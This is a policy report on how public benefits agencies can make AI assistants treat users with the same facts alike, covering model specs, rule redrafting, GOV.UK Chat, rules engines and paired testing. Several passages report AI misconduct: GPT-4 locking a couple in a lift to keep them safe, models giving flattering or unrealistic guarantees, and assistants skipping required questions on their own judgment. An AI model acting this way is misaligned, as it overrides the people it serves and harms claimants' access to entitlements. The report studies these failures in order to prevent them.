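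A user's history can be enough to override a guideline, so an agency should require equal treatment in explicit instructions rather than rely on a default. Under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, preferences a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). If the agency has written that every user must be told the deadline, the model should mention it even to someone whose earlier chats suggest impatience with detail.

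Two other parts of the ranking could produce results an agency didn't intend. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the model follows the later one, so adding an instruction to answer briefly can override an older one to list every condition. Retrieved documents have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives them some. Suppose an agency's manual requires staff to ask for missing bank statements, as the Home Office's did in *Mandalia*. If the software only retrieves that page, the model may treat it as a fact about what staff do, so the agency also has to instruct the model to follow it.

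Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It relies more on the model's judgment and character than OpenAI's document does. It calls a customer such as an agency an "operator", and generally gives an operator's instructions more weight than a user's and less than Anthropic's own. An operator can restrict what Claude does but cannot make it work against the people it is serving. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with, so that they can look elsewhere. These rules matter for GOV.UK Chat, which runs on Claude. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has trained some specialised models that do not fully fit it, so a government buyer should ask which document applies to the model it is getting.

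In law, statute comes first, and neither a contract nor a developer's policy can excuse an agency from it. But a model follows the ranking its developer trained into it, and a contract changes its behaviour only if the supplier alters the training, the settings or the instructions. Suppose a developer's safety rules included a root rule against discussing the sexual abuse of children, and a government used the model to help victims of crime apply for criminal injuries compensation. The agency could not override that rule with its own instructions, so it would have to negotiate with the supplier, buy a different model or send victims of such abuse straight to a trained person.

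### What the developers' rules cover

The published rules on fairness deal mainly with serious wrongs. OpenAI commits not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". The early 2025 version of its Model Spec also had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists separately from the defaults that users can change. Anthropic tells Claude never to help an operator act illegally against users, for instance by "engaging in illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics". An assistant that gave one pensioner the wrong savings limit would probably breach none of these rules.

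OpenAI's firmest limit on personalisation is that it "should never override" any principle above guideline level. OpenAI binds its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, to this limit but only encourages customers who build their own applications to follow it. Mowshowitz reports that the principles in this part of the document did not change in October. An agency that wants the same limit in its own assistant therefore has to write it into the assistant's specification.

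The new section on context comes closer to what an agency needs. OpenAI tells the model that it "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh the benefit of using a remembered fact against the risk that the fact is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. It should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference, and it should keep what a user told it separate from what it inferred. If a user asks how it used the context, it should answer fully and correctly.

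OpenAI expects its model to approach questions objectively. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's position with that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of political disputes. For both companies, neutrality is an aim. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the October revision, acknowledges that the company's models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec.

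### Helping one user and treating users alike

Developers mostly judge helpfulness one conversation at a time, but equal treatment depends on comparing conversations. An excellent reply to one person can still give her an advantage over someone in the same circumstances. The model normally has access to only one conversation, so it can't check whether it told yesterday's user about a discount it mentions today.

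KIberblick describes a principle in the new Model Spec that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This compares a user's answers with those the same user would otherwise have got, not with other users' answers. If memory improves a talkative user's answers and leaves a guarded user's unchanged, neither has reason to wonder, even though only the talkative user benefits.

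An agency can remove much of the conflict by fixing the substance of an answer and letting its presentation vary, in line with the test for lawful differences. But it still has to decide what counts as substance. Suppose a man asks his council's assistant how to report that his daughter has moved out. He may now qualify for the 25% council tax discount for homes with one adult, though he hasn't asked about it. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should probably mention it, because a model should check with a user when it notices an opportunity the user might want. But the assistant would treat people unequally if it mentioned the discount only to those who add "so it's just me and the dog now". The specification should require the assistant to ask how many adults remain, and to mention the discount, whenever anyone reports that an adult has moved out.

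Memory is a poor trigger for such offers. A woman who once mentioned a pregnancy may not want maternity grants to appear in an answer about parking permits, perhaps on a phone she shares with her family. One of OpenAI's examples is a message to colleagues that must not reveal a pregnancy the user mentioned earlier. The agency can instead offer every user a general check for other support. It can't mention every benefit in every answer, because people would stop reading, so it has to choose triggers by how much money is at stake and how often people fail to claim it.

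Advice on how to word a claim is harder to specify, because good advice can look like coaching. Personal Independence Payment, a British disability benefit, depends partly on whether someone can do tasks such as cooking and washing safely, repeatedly, to an acceptable standard and in a reasonable time. Many claimants don't know this and write "I can cook". A welfare adviser would ask what happens if they have to cook again that evening. The assistant should ask everyone who starts a claim the same question, since otherwise the help goes to people who already suspect that wording matters.

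The assistant can then turn the answers into clear sentences and explain the published criteria. It must not add a symptom, exaggerate one or suggest an answer that the claimant has not given. A model trained to please may break these rules, because a stronger statement helps the user. The agency can reduce the risk by telling the assistant to draft only from facts the user has stated and to show which answer supports each sentence. The agency may also have to relax a default. In early 2025, OpenAI's rules required models by default to provide information without giving regulated advice, but let developers, such as an agency, change this.

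Some users say which answer they want: "My ISA doesn't count as savings, does it? Please just confirm." Money in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, does count as savings for Universal Credit. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they want to hear. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) add that the company clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

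A user may also ask outright for a particular conclusion. In the early 2025 version, objectivity and the rule against lying were both user-level defaults, and users can still explicitly override rules at that level. This makes sense for a novelist who wants a dishonest character. But an agency should add a rule, at a level users can't override, that such a request never changes a statement about entitlement. This rule also protects the person who writes "just tell me it's not worth applying".

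### Why models disagree about the same rule

All these instructions are in ordinary language, and models disagree about what ordinary language requires, much as lawyers do. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges responses against written principles and developers use its judgments in training. If a principle is open to several readings, the training signal becomes inconsistent. In one demonstration, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus, the model locked them in to keep them safe.

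For the main experiment, the researchers rewrote 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude as rules. Five open models, with between 27 and 70 billion parameters, judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. This happened in over 85% of conversations for the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. Another of the five most disputed rules prohibited unsupported assumptions about the user, and an agency might write a similar rule about inferred traits.

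These figures make the disagreement look wide because one dissenter in five is enough to count as a dispute. Many of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality, and the models may have split over whether a reply about homework, for example, had to "recognize" equality. If so, the rule is poorly drafted, because it should state when it applies.

He and colleagues measure the extent of disagreement with Shannon entropy. For a yes-or-no judgment, it is

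H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of judges who find that the response complies. Unanimous judges give 0 and an even split gives 1. If five judges divide four to one, H is about 0.72, and if they divide three to two, it is about 0.97.

The researchers then tried two remedies from legal practice. Courts use conventions of interpretation, such as keeping to the literal text or asking what the legislature meant to achieve. The researchers gave all five models the same convention, chosen from 12, and tested them on 5,000 conversations with the five most disputed rules. Entropy was at or near its highest when the models had no convention. Almost any convention helped with the rule about assumptions, but only a few helped with a rule about benefiting humanity.

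Their second remedy was to redraft the rules, as an agency does when it turns a vague statute into regulations. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged them under all 12 conventions. The researchers trained the small model on the hardest conversations, those with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning that at least four of the 12 readings disagreed with the rest. On 5,000 new conversations, redrafting reduced average entropy from 0.413 to 0.033 for a rule about minimising "overall threats to humanity". For a rule about respecting everyone's privacy, property and other rights, entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when the new wording forbade infringing those rights.

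Small changes of wording can alter what a rule demands. The original rule on torture required responses to oppose torture, while the revised one only forbids promoting or condoning it. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a lawyer might. The researchers also accept that a rule can be interpreted consistently but not as its author intended. A benefits agency faces a further danger, because one easy way to make models agree is to delete a word such as "normally", which would fetter officials' discretion.

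Rules can also contradict one another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as social equity and business effectiveness. They put the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how far each reply favoured either value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. On the requests where the models disagreed most, OpenAI's models were five to 13 times as likely to all breach OpenAI's specification. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles that conflict or can be read in several ways. The three models they used to judge compliance agreed with one another only moderately.

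The specifications and models in that experiment are now out of date, and the requests were designed to cause problems. The method is still useful to an agency, because when several models respond differently to the same request, the instructions are probably unclear. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies against more than 100 of the developers' published statements of intended behaviour and found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. In one example, GPT-4.1 gave a user unrealistic guarantees, although OpenAI wanted it to be "rationally optimistic". An agency's assistant could easily do the same to a claimant. OpenAI has since built its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe as a measure of how well models follow its specification.

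### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also use contracts to influence a model's politics. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which lets federal agencies buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that models not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. A supplier that loses a contract for breaking these terms may have to pay for the removal of its system.

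The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance, memorandum M-26-04, on 11 December 2025. It relies heavily on disclosure. Agencies must obtain a supplier's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or system, and guidance for users, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. For more sensitive purchases, agencies can ask about training, bias tests and built-in controls. Agencies should avoid demanding trade secrets such as the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

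Supporters of the order have a reasonable starting point. A government may choose what it buys, and people who need a passport cannot go elsewhere if the official assistant has a hidden political slant. The order cites a model that, when asked for pictures of historical figures, changed the race or sex of some, including popes and Vikings. Google apologised for such images in 2024. Making suppliers disclose their instructions also helps anyone who later has to explain an assistant's answer.

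The objection is that the order sets a political test of its own. It includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the DEI concepts it condemns, but has no matching list from the political right. There is no agreed measure of neutrality, so a supplier cannot be sure what would lose it the contract. Federal staff had similar trouble with an undefined term when they asked ChatGPT which humanities grants related to DEI. Most developers sell much the same model to everyone, so a condition in a federal contract could affect answers far outside government. The First Amendment might limit that. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not use funding to make organisations adopt its views as their own.

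The more practical worry for a benefits assistant is that a cautious supplier may stop testing for racial bias. The order does not require suppliers to stop, and civil rights statutes take precedence over it. The principle of truth-seeking also supports giving a speaker of African American English the same correct answer as anyone else. An agency can make this expectation explicit by asking for equal accuracy in its contract and requiring the supplier to share its test results.

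Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to add the memorandum's requirements to their purchasing policies. That month the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause containing the neutrality principle. The clause would also bar a supplier's system from refusing government work because of the supplier's own policies. As of December 2026, the order and the memorandum appear to remain in force, and courts do not seem to have decided what "ideological neutrality" means.

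### Drafting a clause on equal treatment

When Congress delegates power to an agency, it has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests that people who delegate decisions to AI systems should give them similarly clear limits. A first attempt at an equal treatment clause might be this:

> Treat all users equally. Give users in the same situation the same answer, whatever their background. Use personal characteristics only when they are relevant.

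Few people would object to the clause, but it does not define a situation or specify what makes a characteristic relevant. Consider a woman on Universal Credit who asks, "do i still have to do my job search if ive moved out". Weeks ago she told the assistant that her partner had hit her. The department can suspend work requirements for 13 weeks if a claimant has recently experienced domestic abuse, so the fact is relevant. The clause lets the assistant mention the abuse, but her partner may still be able to read her phone. Another woman with the same history who has never told the assistant about it would hear nothing about the suspension.

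Suppose two tenants with the same income and rent ask whether they can get help with housing costs. One adds "yes or no only", and the assistant replies "Yes". That reply follows her request, and OpenAI's October revision also lets style follow the user's preferences. The other tenant is told "Yes" and that she must claim by Friday to avoid losing money. The clause does not make clear whether both have had "the same answer".

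A second draft deals with both cases:

> 1. Base what you tell users about eligibility, amounts, deadlines, evidence and next steps only on the approved guidance and on facts that the guidance makes relevant.
> 2. If you need a relevant fact that neither the user nor the case record has supplied, ask for it. Do not guess it from a name, writing style or earlier conversation.
> 3. Give users with the same relevant facts the same conclusion, conditions, deadlines and ways to claim or appeal. A request for a short answer or a particular answer does not change this.
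> 4. Within that limit, adapt wording, length, language and format to what the user asks for or needs because of a disability.
> 5. Whenever a topic on the attached list comes up, mention the support listed for it, whoever the user is. Do not reveal what a user said in an earlier conversation unless the user raises it.
> 6. Where the guidance leaves a choice to an official, say so and do not predict the result.
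> 7. If this clause is unclear, choose the reading that gives users with the same relevant facts the same rights.

Without having to disclose anything, both women would now hear that the department can suspend work requirements for several reasons, including illness and domestic abuse, and the assistant would offer details of each. The tenant in a hurry would get a very short answer that still contained Friday's deadline. The last instruction applies the first remedy from He and colleagues by giving every model the same convention for resolving doubt.

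The redraft also fails to cover users who may be in immediate danger. If a user writes that she cannot go on, a strict reading of the first two instructions would have the assistant keep asking about her rent, because no benefits guidance treats her remark as relevant to her claim. The agency needs a separate instruction on immediate danger that ranks above the clause. It also needs someone to maintain the topic list, because the assistant will not tell any user about a benefit that is missing from it.

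Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases. An agency can avoid this by attaching the cases of the woman with the shared phone and the tenant in a hurry to its clause, along with the answers it wants. Before adopting the text, the agency can ask several models to judge sample answers against it, then redraft wherever the models disagree. A benefits lawyer should also review the verdicts on which the models agree, in case they have all made the same mistake.

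## Separating eligibility rules from conversation

An agency that instructs a model to treat users alike still depends on the model to follow that instruction in every conversation. The agency can reduce this dependence by limiting what the model does. The model can answer from approved documents, gather facts for a rules engine, or work as an agent that plans and carries out its own steps. A rules engine is conventional software that applies coded legal rules and gives the same result for the same facts. The British government runs a document-based assistant and is experimenting with agents, while Danish researchers have built a prototype with a rules engine.

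### Answering from documents

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. According to the record the Government Digital Service published in October 2025, software removes documents that are likely to contain personal data or that don't suit a chatbot, leaving about 100,000 pages. It splits these at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. GOV.UK Chat then handles a question in five steps.

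1. Software searches the question for common forms of personal data, such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user.
2. The language model classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer, and chooses a type of response.
3. Software converts the question into numbers and retrieves the passages that match it most closely.
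4. The model writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages.
5. A second call to a model checks the answer for advice, tone and quality before the user sees it.

Later accounts add to the record of the four-week test. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the software also ranks passages by the document's type and how current it is. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the tool gives a partial answer. It can also ask a clarifying question when a message is ambiguous. The Government Digital Service reported in March 2026 that this had helped raise the share of answerable questions the tool answers to 88%. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) gives a figure of 80,000 pages of guidance, but does not explain why this differs from the earlier figure. The basic design was the same in August, when the Government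 Digital Service still described answers based only on GOV.UK guidance.

Personalisation can occur at almost every step. "Who can get Pension Credit?" is a question about guidance, but the model might classify "Should I go for Pension Credit?" as a request for advice and respond differently. Wording also affects which passages the software retrieves. The Government Digital Service reports that matching by meaning works well with different phrasings, "though some edge cases remain". The woman's message, "pension not enough can i get help", would be one of those cases. Clarifying questions help when a message looks ambiguous, but hers looked clear and led to the wrong benefit.

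The filter for personal data does little about any of this. It catches details with a recognisable pattern, such as email addresses, but misses other signs of identity that can shift a model's answers, such as a spelling mistake or a mention of arriving from Eritrea. It might even reject a question from someone who has pasted in an official letter with a helpline number on it.

This design guarantees that everyone's answer comes from the same collection of pages, but two people with the same facts could still get different passages or conclusions. The final check examines one answer at a time and, according to the developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, returns either a pass or a list of the rules that the answer broke. Two answers could therefore both pass while giving different savings limits.

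In return, the agency can cover a wide range of topics, because the software updates its index whenever an official publishes a page and nobody has to code a rule. But the Government Digital Service says it cannot make special fixes for particular questions, because every change has to work across the whole site. If the tool often confuses two benefits, the team has to improve retrieval in general or ask a department to rewrite its guidance.

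### Rules as code

Before a rules engine can apply a law, someone has to write the law as a program, a practice known as rules as code. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces the practice to 1986, when researchers turned the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program.

In 2011 the French government developed OpenFisca, a system that calculates taxes and benefits from facts about a person or household. It can also estimate the cost of a reform, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website. From 2014 a small government team used it to run Mes Aides, a website that estimated people's entitlement to 28 benefits in under seven minutes. More than 4.6 million visitors completed the questions between 2017 and 2019, according to Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022), and the project cost €1.23 million over five years. Mes Aides stopped being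 a government site in 2020, after a dispute about which part of government had the authority to calculate benefits. Its code is still used in a site for people under 30 that covers more than 500 benefits.

Visitors to Mes Aides answered fixed questions, so their tone and spelling could not affect the estimate. They could still get the facts wrong. Some French benefits depend on the individual, and others on the family, the household or the group that files a tax return together. A student who lives with her parents might belong to one of these groups but not another, so she would have to know which one a question meant.

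The code can also be wrong. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, lets programmers place the text of a law beside the code that applies it, so that lawyers can check both. *Catala* (2021) describes coding French family benefits from 27 articles of the social security code in about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. The researchers then found a discrepancy between their program and OpenFisca's. *CUTECat* (2024), which presents a way of testing Catala programs, explains that this can happen even when lawyers and programmers work together, because translating law into code is itself legal interpretation. If the interpretation is mistaken, every family in the same position gets the same wrong amount. Such an error is easier to find and repair than scattered ones, but it affects all those families at once, as the paydays in *Johnson* did.

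Someone also has to keep the code up to date. code.gouv.fr, the French government's catalogue of its software, recorded an update to OpenFisca's French rules in April 2026, with 144 issues still open.

### Why not let the model apply the rules?

Current models can often apply a written rule correctly without an engine. Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells a rules engine, tested where they fail. In one part of the test, an invented law required spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over were exempt (B), but not on orbital missions (C), and anyone with 1,000 hours was exempt regardless (D). An applicant meets the requirement if this expression is true:

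A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D,

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A 25-year-old with 1,500 hours and no licence passes because of D. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of the 68 spacecraft cases wrong, each time by rejecting someone who qualified. When the researchers told it to consider every exemption separately, it wrongly rejected only four people but wrongly accepted 20.

By April, with the original instructions, the model got only one of the 68 wrong, although its name and version number had not changed. The company's engine made no mistakes, which was inevitable because it ran the same rules that defined the right answers.

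Newer models have since replaced the ones in this test, so accuracy is becoming a weaker reason to use an engine. A stronger reason is consistency, because the engine evaluates the same expression for everyone until somebody deliberately edits it. An agency can also show a court which part of the expression failed. As Simpson and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee of consistency covers only this calculation, not whether the agency found all the relevant law or coded it correctly.

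### One claim, step by step

*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that places a language model in front of a rules engine. The engine tracks which questions are possible, required or ruled out at each point and selects the next one. The model only converts the user's reply into one of the permitted answers. The researchers built a prototype from an 11-page Danish guideline on contact with people who had Covid-19. When the prototype asked whether the user lived with the infected person and the user wrote "No way, it is my neighbor", it recorded "No" and displayed that answer under the message.

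The same method could handle a claim for Train & Earn, a New York programme for young people. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version of its rules. Applicants must be out of work. Men who are required to register for a possible military draft, through Selective Service, must have done so. Applicants must also be homeless or runaway youths, have been in foster care, or live in a household that gets food assistance.

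Suppose a 19-year-old man applies. He has slept on friends' sofas since his mother threw him out, and the programme counts this as homelessness.

1. Before anyone applies, staff code the rules and a lawyer checks them. The engine starts with no facts about him.
2. The engine selects the question about work. He types "not since the cafe shut". The model converts this to "working: no", and software checks that "no" is a permitted answer. He can see what it recorded and correct it.
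3. The engine selects the question about Selective Service, and he answers yes.
4. The engine selects "Are you a homeless or runaway youth?" He writes "no im at a mates", and the model records "no".
5. He answers no to the questions about foster care and food assistance. The engine finds him ineligible.

The engine applied the rules correctly, but to a wrong fact. Suppose another man in the same situation answers the question about homelessness with "kind of, sofa surfing since mum kicked me out". The model can't match this to yes or no, so the assistant asks whether he has anywhere permanent to live. He says he doesn't, and the model records "yes". The second man qualifies and the first doesn't, because only the second was asked a follow-up question.

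Chalkidis and colleagues recognise this weakness. Their software can reject a word where the engine needs a date, but it can't tell that a permitted answer is false. The part that interprets replies gives no confidence score, so the software can't flag doubtful interpretations for checking. But if the model infers the answer to a later question from something the user has already written, the user must confirm it before the engine uses it. If the user changes an earlier answer, the software discards any inferences still awaiting confirmation. Even so, showing the first man "homeless: no" would not help him, because he doesn't know that sleeping on a friend's sofa counts as being homeless.

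The Danish team has not yet published accuracy results. It plans to test the prototype on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed. Toles and colleagues tested a similar system on 82 New York benefits, using a language model to simulate the applicants. GPT-4o first wrote a program for each benefit. The software ran the program with no facts about the applicant. Whenever the program stopped because a fact was missing, the software used a model to ask the applicant for it.

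The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of "eligible" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of real entitlements that the system found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On a scale from 0 to 100, the system scored 55.6. When GPT-4o reasoned through the rules without a program, it scored 35.7, about the same as random guessing. But even the better system found only 39% of the entitlements when tested on households chosen to cover as many routes through the rules as possible.

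These figures are out of date because GPT-4o is far behind current models, and an agency would also have people check the code. The errors in gathering facts are still worth testing for. Models asked how old a child was without checking that the household had one. The system lost track of which family member a question was about, and it could not continue when someone replied "I don't know". Toles and colleagues also warn that converting people's replies into data may introduce bias.

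### Letting an agent choose the steps

An agent chooses what to do as well as what to write. Kowalczyk's *Actions, skills and modes* describes an early British government experiment with one, carried out with the GOV.UK Chat team. The agent plans, acts, reviews the result and adapts. The options designers give it include single actions such as "check carer's allowance eligibility", skills for longer processes such as preparing for a baby, and modes that change how it communicates.

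This could help people whose problem crosses several departments. A new parent has to register a birth, claim benefits and apply for a passport, and an agent could put these tasks in a sensible order. The government press release *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* suggests that after someone moves, an agent could update their driving licence, register them with a doctor and register them to vote. It gives late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout.

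Personalisation can affect every choice the agent makes. Kowalczyk imagines that someone planning for retirement might trigger a "careful compliance mode" with extra checks and "more friction", while someone planning for a first child would get a mode suited to exploring options. Both modes may be sensible, but the agency needs a lawful reason to burden one group with more friction. The agent might also run the eligibility check for one carer but offer only local support services to another who describes the same situation in different words.

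An agent guarantees very little sameness between users. They all share the same set of options, and if the eligibility check is a rules engine, it gives the same result whenever the agent runs it with the same facts. The agency can strengthen this guarantee by making software run the check whenever caring comes up and block any statement about eligibility that isn't backed by a result from the engine. The agent then loses some of the freedom that made it useful, but keeps it for tasks such as finding a form or booking an appointment.

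The Government Digital Service plans for GOV.UK Chat to use "agentic loops" (repeated cycles of planning and acting) by March 2027, according to *GOV.UK app*, part of the government's digital roadmap. The October 2025 record will then be a poor guide to how the tool works.

### Restating the question

In any of these designs, the agency can separate what a user asks from how they ask it. One call to a model restates the message, keeping the facts and the legal question but removing tone, self-description and any hint of the answer the user wants. A second call answers from the restatement alone. The messages from the two pensioners with £17,000 in savings would both become "What support can a person over pension age get with this income and £17,000 in savings?"

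Rewriting the user's message takes extra time, and GOV.UK Chat already needed an average of 10.7 seconds per answer in its pilots. It can also remove important details, such as "My husband keeps my bank card", which might look like background but could be a sign of financial abuse. The user's dialect can also affect how the model rewrites the message. The agency should show users the rewritten message so that they can correct it, and run its checks for immediate danger on the original. There don't appear to be any published tests of this method on benefits questions, so an agency should compare answers with and without it before relying on it.

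### Limiting memory

GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official user guide, suggests clearing them before changing topic because this makes answers more accurate. Rather than rely on users to do this, an agency could have the software clear earlier messages whenever the topic changes. The agency could also decide in advance what each kind of stored information may affect.

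| Stored information | What it may affect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Language, text size or format | Presentation | The user chose it |
| An unfinished application | The point at which the user resumes | The user can review the saved answers |
| Earnings, health or a partner | Eligibility | The user confirms that it is still true |
| Guessed traits, mood or past complaints | Nothing | The software does not store it |

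Instructions alone won't reliably enforce these limits. It is safer for the software to store each kind of information separately and pass the model only what is needed for the current step. For example, a model interpreting a reply about rent doesn't need the record of last month's argument about a late payment.

The drawback of separating eligibility rules from conversation is that people will have to confirm facts they have already given. This is tiring for someone with a poor memory and can be distressing for someone who has had to describe violence at home. A confirmation screen can also reveal a secret to anyone else who uses the phone. For the most sensitive facts, the agency may do better to store nothing and offer direct contact with a trained person.

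### Fixing the questions

The order of questions matters because an engine can stop as soon as it has enough facts. If the question about foster care came first and the 19-year-old answered yes, he would qualify for Train & Earn without anyone asking where he slept. That claim would be unaffected, but he might never hear about help with housing.

A model that skips questions on its own judgment is more dangerous. In an illustration by Toles and colleagues, the assistant leaves out the question about homelessness after the applicant says he has registered for Selective Service, because it assumes a "youth" cannot register. But men register at 18, so if the programme counts 19-year-olds as youths, the assistant has removed this man's only way to qualify.

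To prevent this, the agency can use the same wording, order and follow-ups for everyone, and let the software skip a question only when the coded rules make the answer irrelevant. It should also ask about plain facts instead of using legal labels. "Where did you sleep last night?" and "Can you stay there for the next month?" would have produced the same record for both men.

Fixed questions make conversations longer and more rigid. Chalkidis and colleagues cite research in which people complained that such systems felt like "filling out a form", and note that people who are unused to bureaucracy struggle to fit their lives into official categories. The Danish design reduces this rigidity by accepting replies in ordinary language. But its diagrams become hard to understand beyond 20 or 30 activities, and many benefits would need more than that.

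### Leaving room for judgment

Some legal terms cannot be turned into fixed questions without changing the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such terms open-textured because they have clear cases but nobody can settle in advance how they apply to every situation. If programmers code "good reason" for missing an appointment as illness, bereavement or lack of childcare, for example, a claimant whose road has flooded will fail the test, and the software will have fettered the official's discretion.

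An engine can still handle the parts that don't require judgment. It can establish whether the appointment was compulsory and whether the claimant received notice, then pass the claimant's own words to an official, who decides whether the claimant had a good reason. This takes staff time, and different officials may reach different conclusions. Instead letting a model decide what counts as a good reason would bring back the variation the engine was meant to remove.

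The Danish team's other example, from a 21-page guideline on extra grants for students with disabilities, divides the work this way. If a caseworker asks an applicant for more medical information, the engine requires the caseworker to set a deadline but lets them choose the date. The applicant can ask for an extension. If they do nothing, they will get a decision based on the existing evidence, which often means a refusal. The guideline explains this on page 14, where few students are likely to see it, but an assistant connected to the engine could tell every applicant on the day the request arrives.

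## Testing for equal treatment

Fixed questions and a rules engine leave fewer ways for two people with the same facts to get different answers, but an agency has to test the finished service to find out whether this still happens. A paired test asks the assistant the same legal question twice, changing only a feature of the user that should not affect the answer. The published results for GOV.UK Chat illustrate why an overall accuracy score cannot replace this test.

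### What an average leaves out

The Government Digital Service reports that GOV.UK Chat's answers are 90% accurate, up from 76% in its earliest tests. The 90% figure is an average across all topics. Subject experts and automated tools scored the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the answers that failed this demanding test dealt with only part of a question. Staff scored 1,084 answers by hand in the first pilot, which ran on the web, and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in the second, which ran in the app.

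If the 90% accuracy figure covers only the 88% of in-scope questions that the tool answers, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90). In a follow-up survey, 73% of app users found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied, but the unit analysed only 45 responses from the app pilot. These ratings also can't show whether users were treated equally, because a satisfied user doesn't know whether somebody else got a better answer.

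The unit's account of the pilots gives no breakdown by type of user, and an overall figure of 90% is compatible with a large gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of users write fluent English and get accurate answers 94% of the time, while the other 20% write less fluently and get them 74% of the time. The average is

0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 74% = 75.2% + 14.8% = 90%.

The second group would get flawed answers more than four times as often as the first (26% against 6%). If 76% of each group's answers had been free of flaws at the start, the average would have risen by 14 points while the second group's answers got slightly worse.

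The answer rate can hide a similar gap, so a test for equal treatment has to count missing answers as well as wrong ones. In the web pilot, the unit noticed that some people phrased questions in ways the tool could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer.

### Choosing cases and changing one feature

A benefits lawyer first writes a set of invented cases. For each, the lawyer records the conclusion, conditions, deadline and next step that a correct answer must contain. The set should cover common questions and serious mistakes. It should also include cases just below and just above a limit, such as savings of £15,900 and £16,100 for Universal Credit.

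The tester then writes two versions of each case that differ in one feature. The hard part is to change that feature without changing how the law applies.

| Feature | Example of the two versions | What could spoil the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | "My child was ill, so I couldn't come" and "kid sick couldnt come" | The shorter version drops a relevant fact |
| Expected answer | "I think I qualify" and "I don't suppose I qualify" | The two versions ask about different benefits |
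| Name | Emily and Aisha | A privacy filter removes or rejects the name before the model receives it |
| Country of birth | Born in Leeds and born in Eritrea | Immigration status can affect entitlement, so both versions must state it |
| Memory | Earlier chats from two different people | One of the chats mentions a partner or a job |

A second lawyer, who does not know the purpose of the test, should confirm that both versions call for the same answer. Some extra cases should change a fact that does affect the answer, for example by cutting the savings from £17,000 to £15,000. These cases would expose an assistant that told everyone "you may be eligible", which would treat all users alike but help none of them.

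Most published experiments on identity tested models on their own, so the agency should run its cases through the whole service, including the filters, retrieval and memory. The tester should start a new session for each version of a case. The two versions should be sent in random order, close together and on the same model version, because the effect of a model update between them could be mistaken for an effect of the user's wording.

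### Repeating the questions and scoring the answers

Because answers also vary by chance, the tester sends each version several times. If the fluent version gets the right answer in all five runs and the misspelt version in only two, the wording probably affects the answer in that case. A single run of each might have shown no difference.

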